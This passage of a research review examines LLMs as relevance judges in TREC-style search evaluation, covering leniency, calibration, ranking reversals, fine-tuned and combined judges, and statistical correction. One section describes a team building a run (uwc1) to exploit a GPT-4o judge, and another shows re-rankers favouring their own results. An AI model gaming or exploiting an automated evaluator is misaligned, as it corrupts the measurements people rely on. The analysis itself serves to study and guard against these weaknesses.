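Small judges can be about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, so their confidence may not help people choose which labels to check. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to the label it gave. On the 2019 passages, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly marked a passage relevant and 0.989 when it did so wrongly. Qwen's averages were 0.977 and 0.976. Llama showed the widest gap, averaging 0.908 when correct and 0.870 when wrong on the 2020 passages.

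The models' confidence was also high when their choice changed with the order of the passages. In about 75% of these ties, it was above 0.95 in both orders.

When Qwen compared pairs from 2019, its confidence averaged 0.974 for correct choices and 0.946 for wrong ones, so it fell short of certainty by about twice as much when it was wrong. A method trained on human labels might use that small difference. But these four models are so confident on average that a simple cutoff such as 0.95 would miss many of their errors. The test doesn't cover larger models.

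### Leniency in large judges

Large models can be lenient too. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, report how many passages from TREC 2019 to 2021 received the lowest and highest grades from UMBRELA, which uses GPT-4o:

| Grade | Assessors | UMBRELA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, irrelevant | 17,276 | 14,961 | −13% |
| 3, perfectly relevant | 2,429 | 3,063 | +26% |

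Arabzadeh and Clarke report that the assessors gave 17,376 zeros, but the yearly counts in the original UMBRELA paper by Upadhyay and colleagues add up to 17,276.

These totals don't show how the grades differ in the middle of the scale. In the study by Mohtadi and colleagues, GPT-4o graded 33% of the full 2019 passages as 1 and 11% as 2, while the assessors graded 17% as 1 and 20% as 2. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors about whether a passage was on topic, but stricter about whether it answered the query. It graded 20% of passages as 2 or 3, compared with 27% for the assessors and 49% for Llama-3.1-8B.

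Both models were lenient on average, but Llama, the smaller one, was several times more so. GPT-4o's mean bias, calculated from the same label shares, was about 0.04 in 2019 and 0.13 in 2020, while Llama's was 0.42 and 0.49.

GPT-4o was more lenient than human assessors in the TREC 2024 RAG track. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compares UMBRELA, which uses GPT-4o, with assessors who judged 27 queries without help from a model. UMBRELA gave more 1s, 2s and 3s than they did. Of the passages it graded 3, the assessors had graded 384 as 2 and only 263 as 3. This may be partly because the 2024 prompt no longer included the rule reserving a 3 for passages entirely about the topic.

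Newer models also differ in how leniently they grade. On the Brazilian legal searches in *NormasTCU*, graded from 0 to 2, GPT-5-mini's scores were 0.47 above the human average and DeepSeek-V3.2's were 0.08 above. *LEXam* (2025) found that GPT-4o marked law exams more generously than three other large models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Size alone therefore doesn't predict how lenient a model will be.

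On older test collections, some models were stricter than people. Faggioli and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed with TREC-8 assessors on 90% of the documents they had judged non-relevant but only 50% of those they had judged relevant. In a Microsoft study, GPT-4 labelled 44% of a sample from Robust04 "not relevant", compared with 33% for the assessors. One likely reason is that TREC's assessors then used a looser standard, counting a document as relevant if any of it would be useful in a report on the topic. A model can therefore look strict or lenient depending on the standard the human assessors used.

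### Is leniency only a shifted threshold?

Perhaps lenient judges order passages much as people do but set the threshold for each grade too low. If so, someone could compare a sample of the model's labels with human ones and raise the thresholds to match, which would remove most of the errors along with the bias.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Most of the small models' errors are near misses, and changing the prompt can remove nearly all of a large model's leniency. In the tests by Alaofi and colleagues, assessors marked 33% of passages relevant. GPT-4 marked 53% with the shortest prompt but only 31% when it had to explain its answer. Upadhyay and colleagues, who organised TREC's 2025 track, also tried to make judges stricter through the prompt. They told the models not to count mere mentions of a subject, and to take off one or two grades if the passage contained irrelevant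 material. The assessors' scale had no such deduction, so it could also have made the models underrate passages.

But removing the leniency did not make GPT-4 much more accurate, because the new prompt mostly replaced false positives with misses. The share of GPT-4's "relevant" labels that were wrong fell from 44% to 32%, while the share of relevant passages it found fell from about 90% to about 63%. κ, calculated from these figures, rose only from about 0.47 to 0.50.

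Two of the small models, Gemma and Llama, show the same trade-off. With two labels, Gemma found 86% of the relevant 2019 passages but also accepted 52% of the others, while Llama found 59% and accepted 26%. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.34 for Gemma and 0.33 for Llama, so they were about equally good at separating relevant passages from the rest. Gemma was therefore more lenient mostly because it had a lower threshold for accepting a passage. Llama's mean bias was only 0.08, but it missed 41% of the relevant passages, and correcting the remaining bias would not recover them.

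With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o marked 32% of Alaofi's passages relevant, almost the same share as the assessors, so its errors roughly show what remains after the threshold has been corrected. Of the passages it marked relevant, 31% were labelled wrongly, and it missed about a third of the relevant passages. Some of these errors may not be confusion. They correspond to a κ of about 0.52, and the 1998 study of human judges found the same level of agreement between two sets of human labels, although on a different collection.

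A model's error is stronger evidence of confusion when people agree on the right answer. *NormasTCU* has 360 query-document pairs that all their assessors judged irrelevant. DeepSeek-V3.2 graded 23% of them higher, despite having almost no overall bias, and GPT-5-mini did so for 49%. A low threshold for relevance could explain many of GPT-5-mini's errors, but DeepSeek must also have underrated other documents to keep its average so close to the human one.

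Some errors come from misunderstanding the query, and changing the threshold cannot correct them. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* examined the ten queries in each of the 2019 and 2020 collections on which agreement between models and assessors varied most. For "nonconformity in earth science", assessors accepted passages about rock layers, while models took "nonconformity" to mean social opposition. For "what is a alm", some models confused "alm" with "alms". Because the paper selected queries with unstable agreement, these examples show the kinds of error that occur but not how common they are. Across the selected queries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 missed relevant passages more often than they accepted irrelevant ones, which fits GPT-4o's tendency to avoid giving a 2.

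Even here, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the assessor is wrong. For the query "medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation", models rejected passages about CPAP, a treatment that pushes air through a mask, and the paper counts this as a failure by the models. In the original UMBRELA paper, Upadhyay and colleagues examined a CPAP passage for the same query and concluded that the assessor had graded it too high.

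## When do judgment errors change the ranking of systems?

A judge's errors change the order of two systems when they help the worse one more than the better one, by more than the true gap in quality. A very lenient judge can still rank systems correctly if it is about equally lenient to all of them. On real leaderboards, most errors cancel out, but enough remain to reorder systems of similar quality and sometimes to move one system many places.

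### Equal error rates shrink the gaps

The equation that Collot and colleagues use for choosing judges also applies to search. If a share *p* of a system's results are relevant (its true precision), a judge with sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp* measures

$$m=Se\cdot p+(1-Sp)(1-p)=(Se+Sp-1)\,p+(1-Sp)$$

*Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) derives the same equation for the case where an expert spot-checks the work of cheap human assessors.

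If a judge has the same sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*) on every system, and Youden's J (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) is positive, its errors change the scores but not the ranking. J shrinks every gap between systems by the same factor, and 1 − *Sp* adds the same amount to every score.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.65 has a J of 0.5. If system A has a true precision of 0.60 and system B has 0.50, the judge's scores are 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.65 for A and 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.60 for B. Both scores are too high and the gap is halved, but A is still ahead.

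The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap takes about four times as many queries. If each system returns one result per query, a standard formula that Goldberg and colleagues use gives about 190 queries for the true gap to reach significance at the 5% level, and about 720 for the gap measured with this judge.

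When J is close to 0, no amount of data helps. In the study by Balog and colleagues, Gemini 1 Nano's labels were no better than chance. With those labels, 14 different rankings of the 2019 passages scored between 0.58 and 0.63, compared with between 0.51 and 0.89 with human labels.

The guarantee about order holds only for yes-or-no labels. With four grades, a judge can treat every system alike and still reverse the order of two of them. Suppose 60% of one system's results deserve a 3 and the rest a 0, for an average of 1.8, while 80% of another's deserve a 2 and the rest a 0, for an average of 1.6. A judge that turns every 3 into a 2 and makes no other mistake will give the first system an average of 1.2 and the second 1.6. Systems with more 3s usually have more 2s as well, which may be why one entry in the LLMJudge challenge ranked systems well without ever giving a 3.

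### Uneven error rates can reverse the order

The rates in the equation can differ between systems, even though a search judge normally sees only the query and the document, not which system returned it. The rates apply to the documents each system returns, and systems fail in different ways. A word-matching system returns irrelevant passages full of the query's words, which some small judges tend to accept. Another system's irrelevant passages may be easier to reject.

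Suppose the judge in the example wrongly accepts 50% of B's irrelevant results but 35% of A's. B's measured score is then 0.85 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.675, above A's 0.65, even though A's true score is ten percentage points higher.

In general, let *ε* be the judge's extra sensitivity on B's relevant results and *δ* its extra false-positive rate on B's irrelevant ones, both compared with its rates on A. B overtakes A when

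$$\varepsilon\,p_B+\delta\,(1-p_B)>J\,(p_A-p_B)$$

where J comes from the judge's rates on A. The left side is the undeserved help that B receives, and the right side is the true gap after shrinking. The table shows how large *δ* must be to bring B level with A when B's true precision is 0.50 and *ε* is 0:

| True gap between A and B | *Se* 0.85, *Sp* 0.65 | *Se* 0.95, *Sp* 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 18 points |
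| 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |
| 2 points | 2 points | 3.6 points |

The more accurate judge is safer because it preserves more of the gap between the systems. It also makes fewer errors, so its error rates have less room to differ between them. But if the systems are only two points apart, it reverses their order once it accepts more than 8.6% of B's irrelevant results compared with 5% of A's. Adding queries doesn't help, because it reduces only random error and makes the wrong order look more certain.

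When precision is low, an uneven false-positive rate does more damage than uneven sensitivity. If B's precision is 0.20, raising the false-positive rate on B by five points adds four points to its score, while raising sensitivity by five points adds one. This may help to explain a result from Carterette and Soboroff (2010), who simulated assessors making large, systematic errors in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*. They used the methods of a TREC track that collected few labels per query but covered many queries. Average scores were robust, but the errors could change the ranking of systems considerably. The simulated assessors included optimists, pessimists and lazy workers, and Goldberg and colleagues report that the pessimists gave the best results overall, even though they lowered the systems' scores. If the same is true of models, the leniency of most small judges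 is more harmful than strictness would be.

Researchers often don't know whether a judge's error rates are equal, and this can change their conclusions. In an example from Goldberg and colleagues, hired judges labelled eBay's top three results for two samples of queries about a month apart. The share of relevant results rose from 62.6% to 63.9%, a significant increase by an ordinary test (p = 0.011). An expert then checked 143 labels and found that the judges had accepted 73% of the relevant results and rejected 80% of the irrelevant ones. After Goldberg and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in these two rates, p rose to 0.84.

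Their calculation treats that uncertainty as separate for each sample. This makes sense only if the judges' error rates could have differed between the samples. They could have, because different people may have judged each one. If the error rates were the same for both samples, they would change the size of the gap but not its direction, and the original test would still be valid.

### TREC 2024: most errors cancelled

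*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* gives the best evidence that judgment errors cancel out on a real leaderboard. It covers 77 runs that 19 teams submitted to the TREC 2024 RAG track. The queries came from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so GPT-4o, the model behind UMBRELA, is unlikely to have been trained on human labels for them.

On the 27 queries that NIST's assessors judged without help from a model, UMBRELA was the more lenient judge, but the two leaderboards were very similar. The table compares τ for whole runs, with scores averaged over the 27 queries, and τ for single queries:

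| Measure | τ, whole runs | τ, average for single queries |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

By nDCG@20, UMBRELA and the assessors ranked about 22% of the pairs of runs in opposite orders on a typical query, but only about 5% after averaging scores across queries. Most of UMBRELA's errors must have helped different runs on different queries, because averaging would not have removed the disagreement if they had favoured the same runs every time.

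Some disagreements could not regularly benefit any search system. For a query about what Marius changed in the Roman Empire, one passage described him through a series of clues without naming him. UMBRELA gave it a 3 and the assessor gave it a 0. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", the assessor gave a 3 to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage, and UMBRELA gave it a 0.

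The study concludes that UMBRELA's labels can replace human ones for scoring whole runs. Nobody else judged the same queries, so it doesn't show how a second person's labels would have compared. Its other main conclusion, that combining people with UMBRELA brings no obvious benefit, is less certain. To test this, NIST's assessors either corrected UMBRELA's labels or judged only the passages that UMBRELA had not marked 0. They used different queries from the 27, so differences between the queries could have hidden a modest benefit.

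### The best runs of 2024

The overall τ is 0.89, but the two rankings agree much less near the top. Clarke and Dietz found a τ of only 0.51 among the best 20 runs. They also found that the run ranked first with UMBRELA's labels was fifth with human labels, and the run ranked first with human labels was sixth with UMBRELA's. Another run, uwc1, was fifth with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human labels.

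Clarke's team built uwc1 to exploit a model judge. They collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them. GPT-4o then compared the highest-graded documents in pairs, and the team ranked the documents mainly by those comparisons.

The equation shows why this works. If a system returns only results that the judge has already accepted, the judge's false-positive rate on that system is 100%. The team's prompts differed from UMBRELA's, so the errors overlapped only partly, but that was enough to gain 23 places.

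Using a model judge to rank results can also improve a system. Clarke's team used one to reorder the track's baseline run, which rose from ninth to fourth place when scored with human labels and from seventh to third with UMBRELA's. The judge's labels contain real information about relevance, so developers have good reason to use them even if they aren't trying to game the evaluation.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did this. They reordered every run by UMBRELA's own labels and scored the reordered runs with both UMBRELA's labels and human ones. The reordering generally improved the runs by human standards. But among the best 60 runs, τ fell from about 0.85 to 0.63. Among the best five it was −0.40, so seven of the ten pairs were in opposite orders under the two sets of labels. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with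 human ones.

This is a worst case, because the ranker and the judge used the same labels. The reordering also made the runs more alike. The human scores of those twelve runs differ by no more than 0.04, so a second human judge might also have ranked many of them differently. The inflated scores are stronger evidence of a problem, since near-ties can't explain a jump from about 0.70 to 0.95.

Other leaderboards show better agreement at the top. *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* studied 28 runs from a TREC track on conversational search. When GPT-3.5 labelled the whole pool, with an ideal answer in the prompt as a guide, its labels ranked the ten best runs by nDCG@5 in the same order as the human labels did.

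The retrieval task at TREC 2025 falls in between. Upadhyay and colleagues report that, for 46 runs, the rankings from human labels and from a group of five models had the same run first, the same run second, and the same ten runs in the top ten. Within those ten, 11 of the 45 pairs were in opposite orders, for a τ of 0.51. But the runs that people ranked third to tenth were all within 0.045 of each other, so most of the reversals involved runs of similar quality. A low τ among the top runs may therefore mean only that they are similar in quality.

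### Do model judges favour rankers built on language models?

Clarke's team set out to exploit the judge, but a system might also benefit without anyone intending it. The six artificial rankings that Balog and colleagues built from human labels, one perfect and five damaged, provide a test. They reordered the same 100 passages per query, found by BM25, as the ordinary rankers did. The ordinary rankers included RankT5, a language model with 3 billion parameters that its developers had trained to rank, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which compared passages in pairs. Their nDCG@10 scores on the 2019 queries were:

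| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.864 |
| Most damaged | 0.713 | 0.782 | 0.783 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as ranker | 0.747 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.689 | 0.712 |

The perfect ranking beats RankT5 by 0.16 with human labels but loses to it by 0.05 with Gemini 1.5 Pro's. On both the 2019 and the 2020 queries, Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels placed all seven rankers that use language models above all six artificial rankings. Balog and colleagues conclude that model judges are clearly and substantially biased towards language-model rankers.

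The reversal is real, but it could have causes other than bias. The perfect ranking was scored with the same human labels that produced it, so it benefits from all the assessors' quirks and mistakes. A second person would also have scored it lower. The best of Parry and colleagues' human rankings scored only 0.81 against the original labels. BM25 uses no language model, yet its score rose by 0.21 when Pro replaced the assessors, slightly more than RankT5's gain of 0.19.

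BM25's gain doesn't show that Pro treated the two systems equally. Equal error rates should have shrunk the gap between their scores. The gap between the perfect ranking and the most damaged one fell from 0.18 to 0.08, but RankT5's lead over BM25 fell only from 0.23 to 0.20. Pro may have favoured RankT5, or errors in the human labels may have already shrunk RankT5's lead in the assessors' scores. A second set of human labels for the same rankings could distinguish between these explanations.

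A comparison of two ordinary rankers avoids this problem. Both compared passages in pairs, one using Google's older FLAN-UL2 model and the other Gemini 1.5 Flash. On the 2020 queries, FLAN-UL2 scored slightly higher than Flash under the assessors' labels (0.718 to 0.699), but the difference was not statistically significant. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, Flash, which is from the same model family, scored higher (0.933 to 0.917), and the difference was significant. This is consistent with a bias towards similar models, but the gaps are small and this is only one pair of rankers.

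The bias, if there is one, seems to depend on which passages a ranker chooses rather than who wrote them. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query–passage pairs, Pro's grades did not rise. If anything, Pro gave slightly more low grades. Such a bias would therefore be most likely to hurt developers of a new kind of search system that finds good documents language models tend to undervalue.

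### TREC 2025 support scores

A judge can also be uneven when it checks whether sources support an answer. At TREC 2025, systems wrote answers of up to 400 words and cited documents for their sentences. For 17 queries, NIST's assessors checked the first document cited for each sentence. A sentence earned 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and a run's weighted recall is the average score of all its sentences. The open model gpt-oss-120b then did the same job.

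Upadhyay and colleagues report a high τ between the two sets of scores and call the model a reliable surrogate for comparing whole runs. It was more lenient than the assessors to all 55 runs that both of them scored, but by very different amounts:

| Run | Assessors: score | Assessors: place | gpt-oss-120b: score | gpt-oss-120b: place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.484 | 17 | 0.793 | 6 |
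| rag25_qwen3_20_ag | 0.458 | 22 | 0.508 | 35 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.412 | 28 | 0.680 | 16 |

The assessors' scores for the first two runs are almost tied, but the model scored one run 0.31 higher than the assessors did and the other only 0.05 higher. It also reversed the order of the second and third runs. Someone using only the model's scores would see a clear winner in each comparison.

No second assessor checked the same sentences, so we can't tell whether the model or the people were right about these runs. Partial support is also a matter of judgment, and the model may have been more lenient about it than people are. If so, a run that often cites partly relevant documents would gain more than one whose citations support a sentence fully or not at all. Even so, a high τ for the whole leaderboard didn't guarantee that the model and the people would rank any particular run similarly.

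### Filling gaps in human labels

Leniency also becomes uneven when people label some systems' results and a model labels others'. Mixing labels this way is tempting when a new system returns documents outside the pool that people labeled, because unlabeled documents usually count as irrelevant and a model could label them cheaply.

In the running example, suppose people have labelled all of A's results and the model labels all of B's. A's measured precision is 0.60, which is its true precision. B's measured precision is also 0.60, although its true precision is 0.50. The ten-point gap disappears, even though the model would have ranked the two systems correctly if it had labelled both.

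Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested this on the 28 conversational-search runs. They took one run at a time, deleted the human labels for passages that no other run had returned, and had GPT-3.5 replace them. A run moved further from its original rank when a larger share of its top ten passages needed new labels. GPT-3.5 tended to give higher grades than the human assessors, which benefited only the run with missing labels.

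With a small Llama model in place of GPT-3.5, the number of missing labels made little difference. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues think this is because the Llama model agreed more closely with the assessors and was less lenient. When a judge is as lenient as GPT-3.5, they recommend having it relabel the whole pool so that all runs are treated alike. When GPT-3.5 relabelled the whole pool, τ was about 0.84 to 0.85 for nDCG over the first three or five results. However, this approach discards the human labels people have already paid for.

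### The choice of search measure

The same labels can give a more reliable leaderboard with one measure of search quality than with another. *NormasTCU* compares 15 search systems on 46 queries about Brazilian legal documents, using labels from three models and four human experts. The leaderboards based on the models' labels often had a τ above 0.90 with the leaderboard based on the experts' combined labels when systems were scored by nDCG@10 or by mean reciprocal rank, which depends on how high the first relevant document appears. They were less reliable when systems were scored by P@10 or R@10, the precision and recall of the first ten results.

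One reason may be that the systems' P@10 scores were very close. Across all 46 queries, the best system found 88 relevant documents in 460 top-ten positions, and the worst found 63. A few wrong labels could swap two systems in the ranking. nDCG@10 also gives more weight to documents near the top, where the systems differed more.

Leniency probably affects P@10 more than nDCG as well. P@10 counts each document as either relevant or not, and in these results it appears to give partly relevant documents full credit. If so, a document that the model wrongly grades 1 instead of 0 counts as much as a perfect answer in P@10, but less than one in nDCG. GPT-5-mini marks 597 of the 812 documents as at least partly relevant, compared with 299 in the experts' combined labels.

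A judge's average leniency poorly predicted how closely its leaderboards matched the experts'. Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model, was about as lenient as GPT-5-mini and far more lenient than DeepSeek-V3.2, but its leaderboards were often closer to the experts' than DeepSeek-V3.2's were. Some of the models' leaderboards were closer to the experts' combined leaderboard than an individual expert's was, although the combined leaderboard included that expert's labels.

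The 15 systems behind these results are an easy set in one respect, since eight are versions of BM25 and two more rerank BM25's results. *NormasTCU*'s advice against using model labels with precision or recall is too broad as a general rule. At TREC 2024, UMBRELA's τ was higher for recall over 100 results (0.929) than for nDCG over 20 (0.890). Longer lists contain more labels, so more of the errors average out.

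### Does a larger judge make errors more even?

Increasing a judge's size reduces random error more reliably than it reduces uneven error. A larger judge usually has higher sensitivity and specificity, which preserves more of each gap between systems and leaves fewer errors that could be uneven. This probably partly explains why GPT-4o reversed far fewer pairs of runs than FLAN-T5-large did on the 2020 leaderboard. But the remaining errors may still affect some systems more than others.

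In the experiment by Balog and colleagues, better labels did little to improve the ranking of systems once a judge was clearly above chance. On the 2019 passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a two-grade κ of 0.46 and the older Gemini 1 Pro had 0.34, but both had a τ of 0.077 across all 14 rankings. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as 1.5 Pro, with a τ of 0.033 in 2019 and the same τ as 1.5 Pro in 2020, 0.143. The large ranking shifts at TREC 2024 and 2025 also occurred with capable judges, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b.

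A larger judge could share more errors with the best systems, because developers build those systems from similar models. No study covered here measures a judge's error rates on each system across a range of model sizes, so it isn't clear how common this is.

Researchers can check a particular judge by having people label a sample of each system's results and comparing the judge's error rates between systems. In the running example, a ten-point difference in false-positive rates is enough to bring B level with A. Detecting that difference four times out of five takes about 370 irrelevant results from each system. If the systems are only two points apart, a two-point difference in false-positive rates is enough, and detecting it takes about 9,000 irrelevant results from each. That is nearly as many labels as in the TREC 2020 passage collection, so for close comparisons it may be cheaper to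 have people judge the systems directly.

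## Can a small judge be trained, combined or corrected to match a large one?

A small judge can match a large one after training on labels from the same kind of search, and a panel of small judges can rank search systems about as well as a single large model. Statistical correction uses a sample of human labels to fix the average of the judge's labels, but it doesn't change the individual labels. It therefore helps a judge that scores systems, but not a screener or a monitor, whose users act on individual labels.

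### Fine-tuning on human labels

The French search engine Qwant needed labels for millions of query–document pairs, too many for a large model to label. Fitte-Rey, Amrouche and Deveaud (2025), in *Augmented Relevance Datasets with Fine-Tuned Small LLMs*, fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 labelled pairs and used another 250 to check progress. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The examples were split evenly among the four relevance grades, because models trained on an uneven mix mostly predict the most common grade.

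They then compared the models' labels with human ones on about 5,600 other pairs. In this table, τ compares the order in which the judge and the humans placed the documents for one query, not the order of search systems:

| Model | κ before | κ after | τ before | τ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
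| GPT-4, prompted only | 0.34 | – | 0.67 | – |

Gemma and Llama improved to match GPT-4 while using a short prompt that asks only for a score. On Qwant's hardware, Gemma could label 46 pairs a second with this prompt, compared with six when it explained its reasoning first. Qwen did not improve, because it never learned to recognise "partly relevant" documents.

The comparison favours the trained models because their training and test labels came from the same company and followed the same guidelines. Even so, the best trained model disagreed with the human grade on 49% of the pairs. Fitte-Rey and colleagues therefore warn against mixing model labels with human ones, and GPT-3.5's uneven leniency in the conversational-search experiment also suggests that they shouldn't be mixed.

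More training labels do not always help. *JudgeBlender* reports that Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on the LLMJudge challenge's 7,263 practice labels, had a κ of 0.18 on the challenge's test set. Adding the TREC labels from 2019 to 2021 to the training data lowered κ to 0.15. Without fine-tuning, the same model reached 0.25 when prompted to decide whether the passage was relevant before grading it.

### Re-rankers as judges

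Some small models have already had training that is close to what a judge needs. The developers of monoT5, a re-ranker, trained it on a large public set of queries and passages to print "true" if a passage is relevant and "false" if not. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* simply uses that word as the label, so the method needs no new human labels. The table sets its two-grade κ values beside those that Farzi and Dietz report for models using UMBRELA's prompt:

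| Judge | Parameters | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large, prompted | 783 million | 0.292 | 0.231 | 0.209 |
| monoT5-large | 770 million | 0.425 | 0.323 | 0.291 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 8 billion | 0.244 | 0.187 | 0.315 |
| Rank1-7B | 7 billion | 0.429 | 0.450 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | unpublished | 0.499 | 0.450 | 0.418 |

FLAN-T5-large and monoT5-large are related models of almost the same size, so most of the difference between them probably comes from training. On the two older collections, monoT5-large also beats a prompted model ten times larger. Its advantage shrinks on later collections, which use different passages from those it was trained on. On the 2022 passages, its κ was 0.246, against 0.421 for GPT-4o. Rank1-7B, which writes out its reasoning before printing "true" or "false", held up much better.

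According to the paper, re-rankers match or beat UMBRELA on κ in roughly 40% of cases. This seems to be the share of collections (two of five) on which the best of six re-rankers did so. No monoT5 model did so on any collection.

Other re-rankers output only a score, so someone has to choose a cutoff above which a passage counts as relevant. The researchers chose it using human labels from a different year of TREC, but the best cutoff can change from year to year. For RankLLaMA-13B, the cutoff that gave the best leaderboard by mean reciprocal rank was about 5 on the 2022 passages and about 0 on the 2023 passages.

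More seriously, each re-ranker tends to give the highest score to the search results it ranked itself, followed by those of its own family. The 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA judge put its own results first and those of the 13-billion version second, while the larger judge did the reverse. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges also scored Rank1's results far too low, in some cases close to the BM25 baseline, although with human labels on the 2019 queries Rank1-7B had a mean average precision of 0.40 and BM25 had 0.25. A re-ranker is therefore a poor judge for any leaderboard that includes itself or other models from its family.

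### One classifier per topic

Gienapp and colleagues train a separate classifier for each topic rather than a general one. Each classifier is monoT5 with its own LoRA weights, trained only on the labels that one assessor gave to that topic's documents. They want it to overfit to what that person meant by that query, even though this makes it useless for anything else. This fits their suggestion that judging relevance is mostly a matter of calibration, since even a large prompted model isn't calibrated to a particular assessor's threshold for relevance.

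When trained on 64 to 256 human labels per topic from the TREC 2020 collection, the classifiers had an α of 0.81 to 0.88 with the assessors, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for the prompted models. But the collection has only about 210 labelled passages per topic, and the researchers measured α on all of them, including those used for training. A training set of 64 labels would cover about 30% of these passages, and one of 192 would cover nearly all. The leaderboards in this comparison also use the human labels for the training passages and the classifiers' labels only for the rest.

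The Robust04 experiment is a cleaner test, because each selected topic has about 1,500 labels, most of which were kept out of training. The small classifiers still found most of the relevant documents, but precision fell to between 0.70 and 0.75, so 25 to 30% of the documents they labeled relevant were not. This is still a good result when only about one document in eight is relevant.

Gienapp and colleagues advise collecting 100 to 200 labels per topic. For the 54 topics of 2020, that is 5,400 to 10,800 labels, compared with 11,386 in the whole human-labelled pool. The method would therefore save little on a new collection of that kind. It is more useful for an old collection, when a new system returns passages that nobody has judged. Each classifier works for only one topic, so nobody can use it as a general search engine, which removes one source of circularity. Using it to rank results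 for its own topic would amount to training on the test set.

### Combining small judges

If several judges make different mistakes, their average should be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose that each of *k* judges makes errors with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*. The variance of the average error is then

$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

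When the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and averaging three judges cuts the variance to a third. When *r* is 0.5, three judges cut it only to two-thirds, and no number of judges can cut it below half. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, so if each one overrates passages by half a grade on average, the panel does too.

*JudgeBlender* tested this on the LLMJudge data with two kinds of panel. One gave three different prompts to Llama-3-8B, and the other used three models from different developers, each with its own prompt. The panels took a majority vote or an average, and when all three judges disagreed, the voting panels needed a rule such as averaging the grades. The table shows the panel of three models with that rule, next to its members and two GPT-4o judges from the same paper:

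| Judge | κ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.083 | 0.927 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.188 | 0.944 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.245 | 0.935 |
| Panel of the three | 0.255 | 0.961 |
| GPT-4o, two-step prompt | 0.239 | 0.897 |
| GPT-4o, asked to explain its grade | 0.252 | 0.901 |

The panel did slightly better than its best member on both measures, and better than these two GPT-4o judges. But the paper leaves out the GPT-4o entry that used UMBRELA's prompt, which had a κ of 0.286 on the same passages. The panel's lead over Gemma-7B in τ is also smaller than the variation between two runs of Llama-3-8B. That model appears in both panels with what the paper describes as the same two-step prompt, and its τ was 0.935 in one and 0.914 in the other.

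Voting did not remove the leniency that is common among small judges. With its labels reduced to two grades, the panel marked 39% of the passages as relevant, compared with 27% for the assessors. Models from different developers may share other errors. Fröbe and colleagues report in the title of a 2025 paper, cited in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, that model assessors agree with one another more than with human ones.

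A panel can run without human labels, but checking that it works requires them. It uses as much computation as all its members combined, so three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters take about as much computation per passage as one model of 22 billion. Disagreement within the panel may be a useful sign that an item should go to a stronger model.

### Correcting the average with known error rates

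If a judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can recover a system's true score from the measured one. The starting point is the previous section's equation for measured precision, *m* = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)*p* + (1 − *Sp*). Subtracting (1 − *Sp*) from both sides and dividing by (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) gives

$$\hat p=\frac{m+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the previous section's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.65, and it measures system A at 0.65. The estimate is (0.65 + 0.65 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, which is A's true precision. For system B, measured at 0.60, the estimate is 0.25/0.50 = 0.50, also the true value.

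In practice, people have to estimate the two rates from a sample that they and the judge have both labelled, and dividing by Youden's J magnifies any error in those estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the resulting confidence interval. In one example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, they say about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide. That example is favourable because the measured rate of 0.3 corrects to a true rate of zero. At a measured rate of 0.5, the same formula gives an interval about 0.21 wide.

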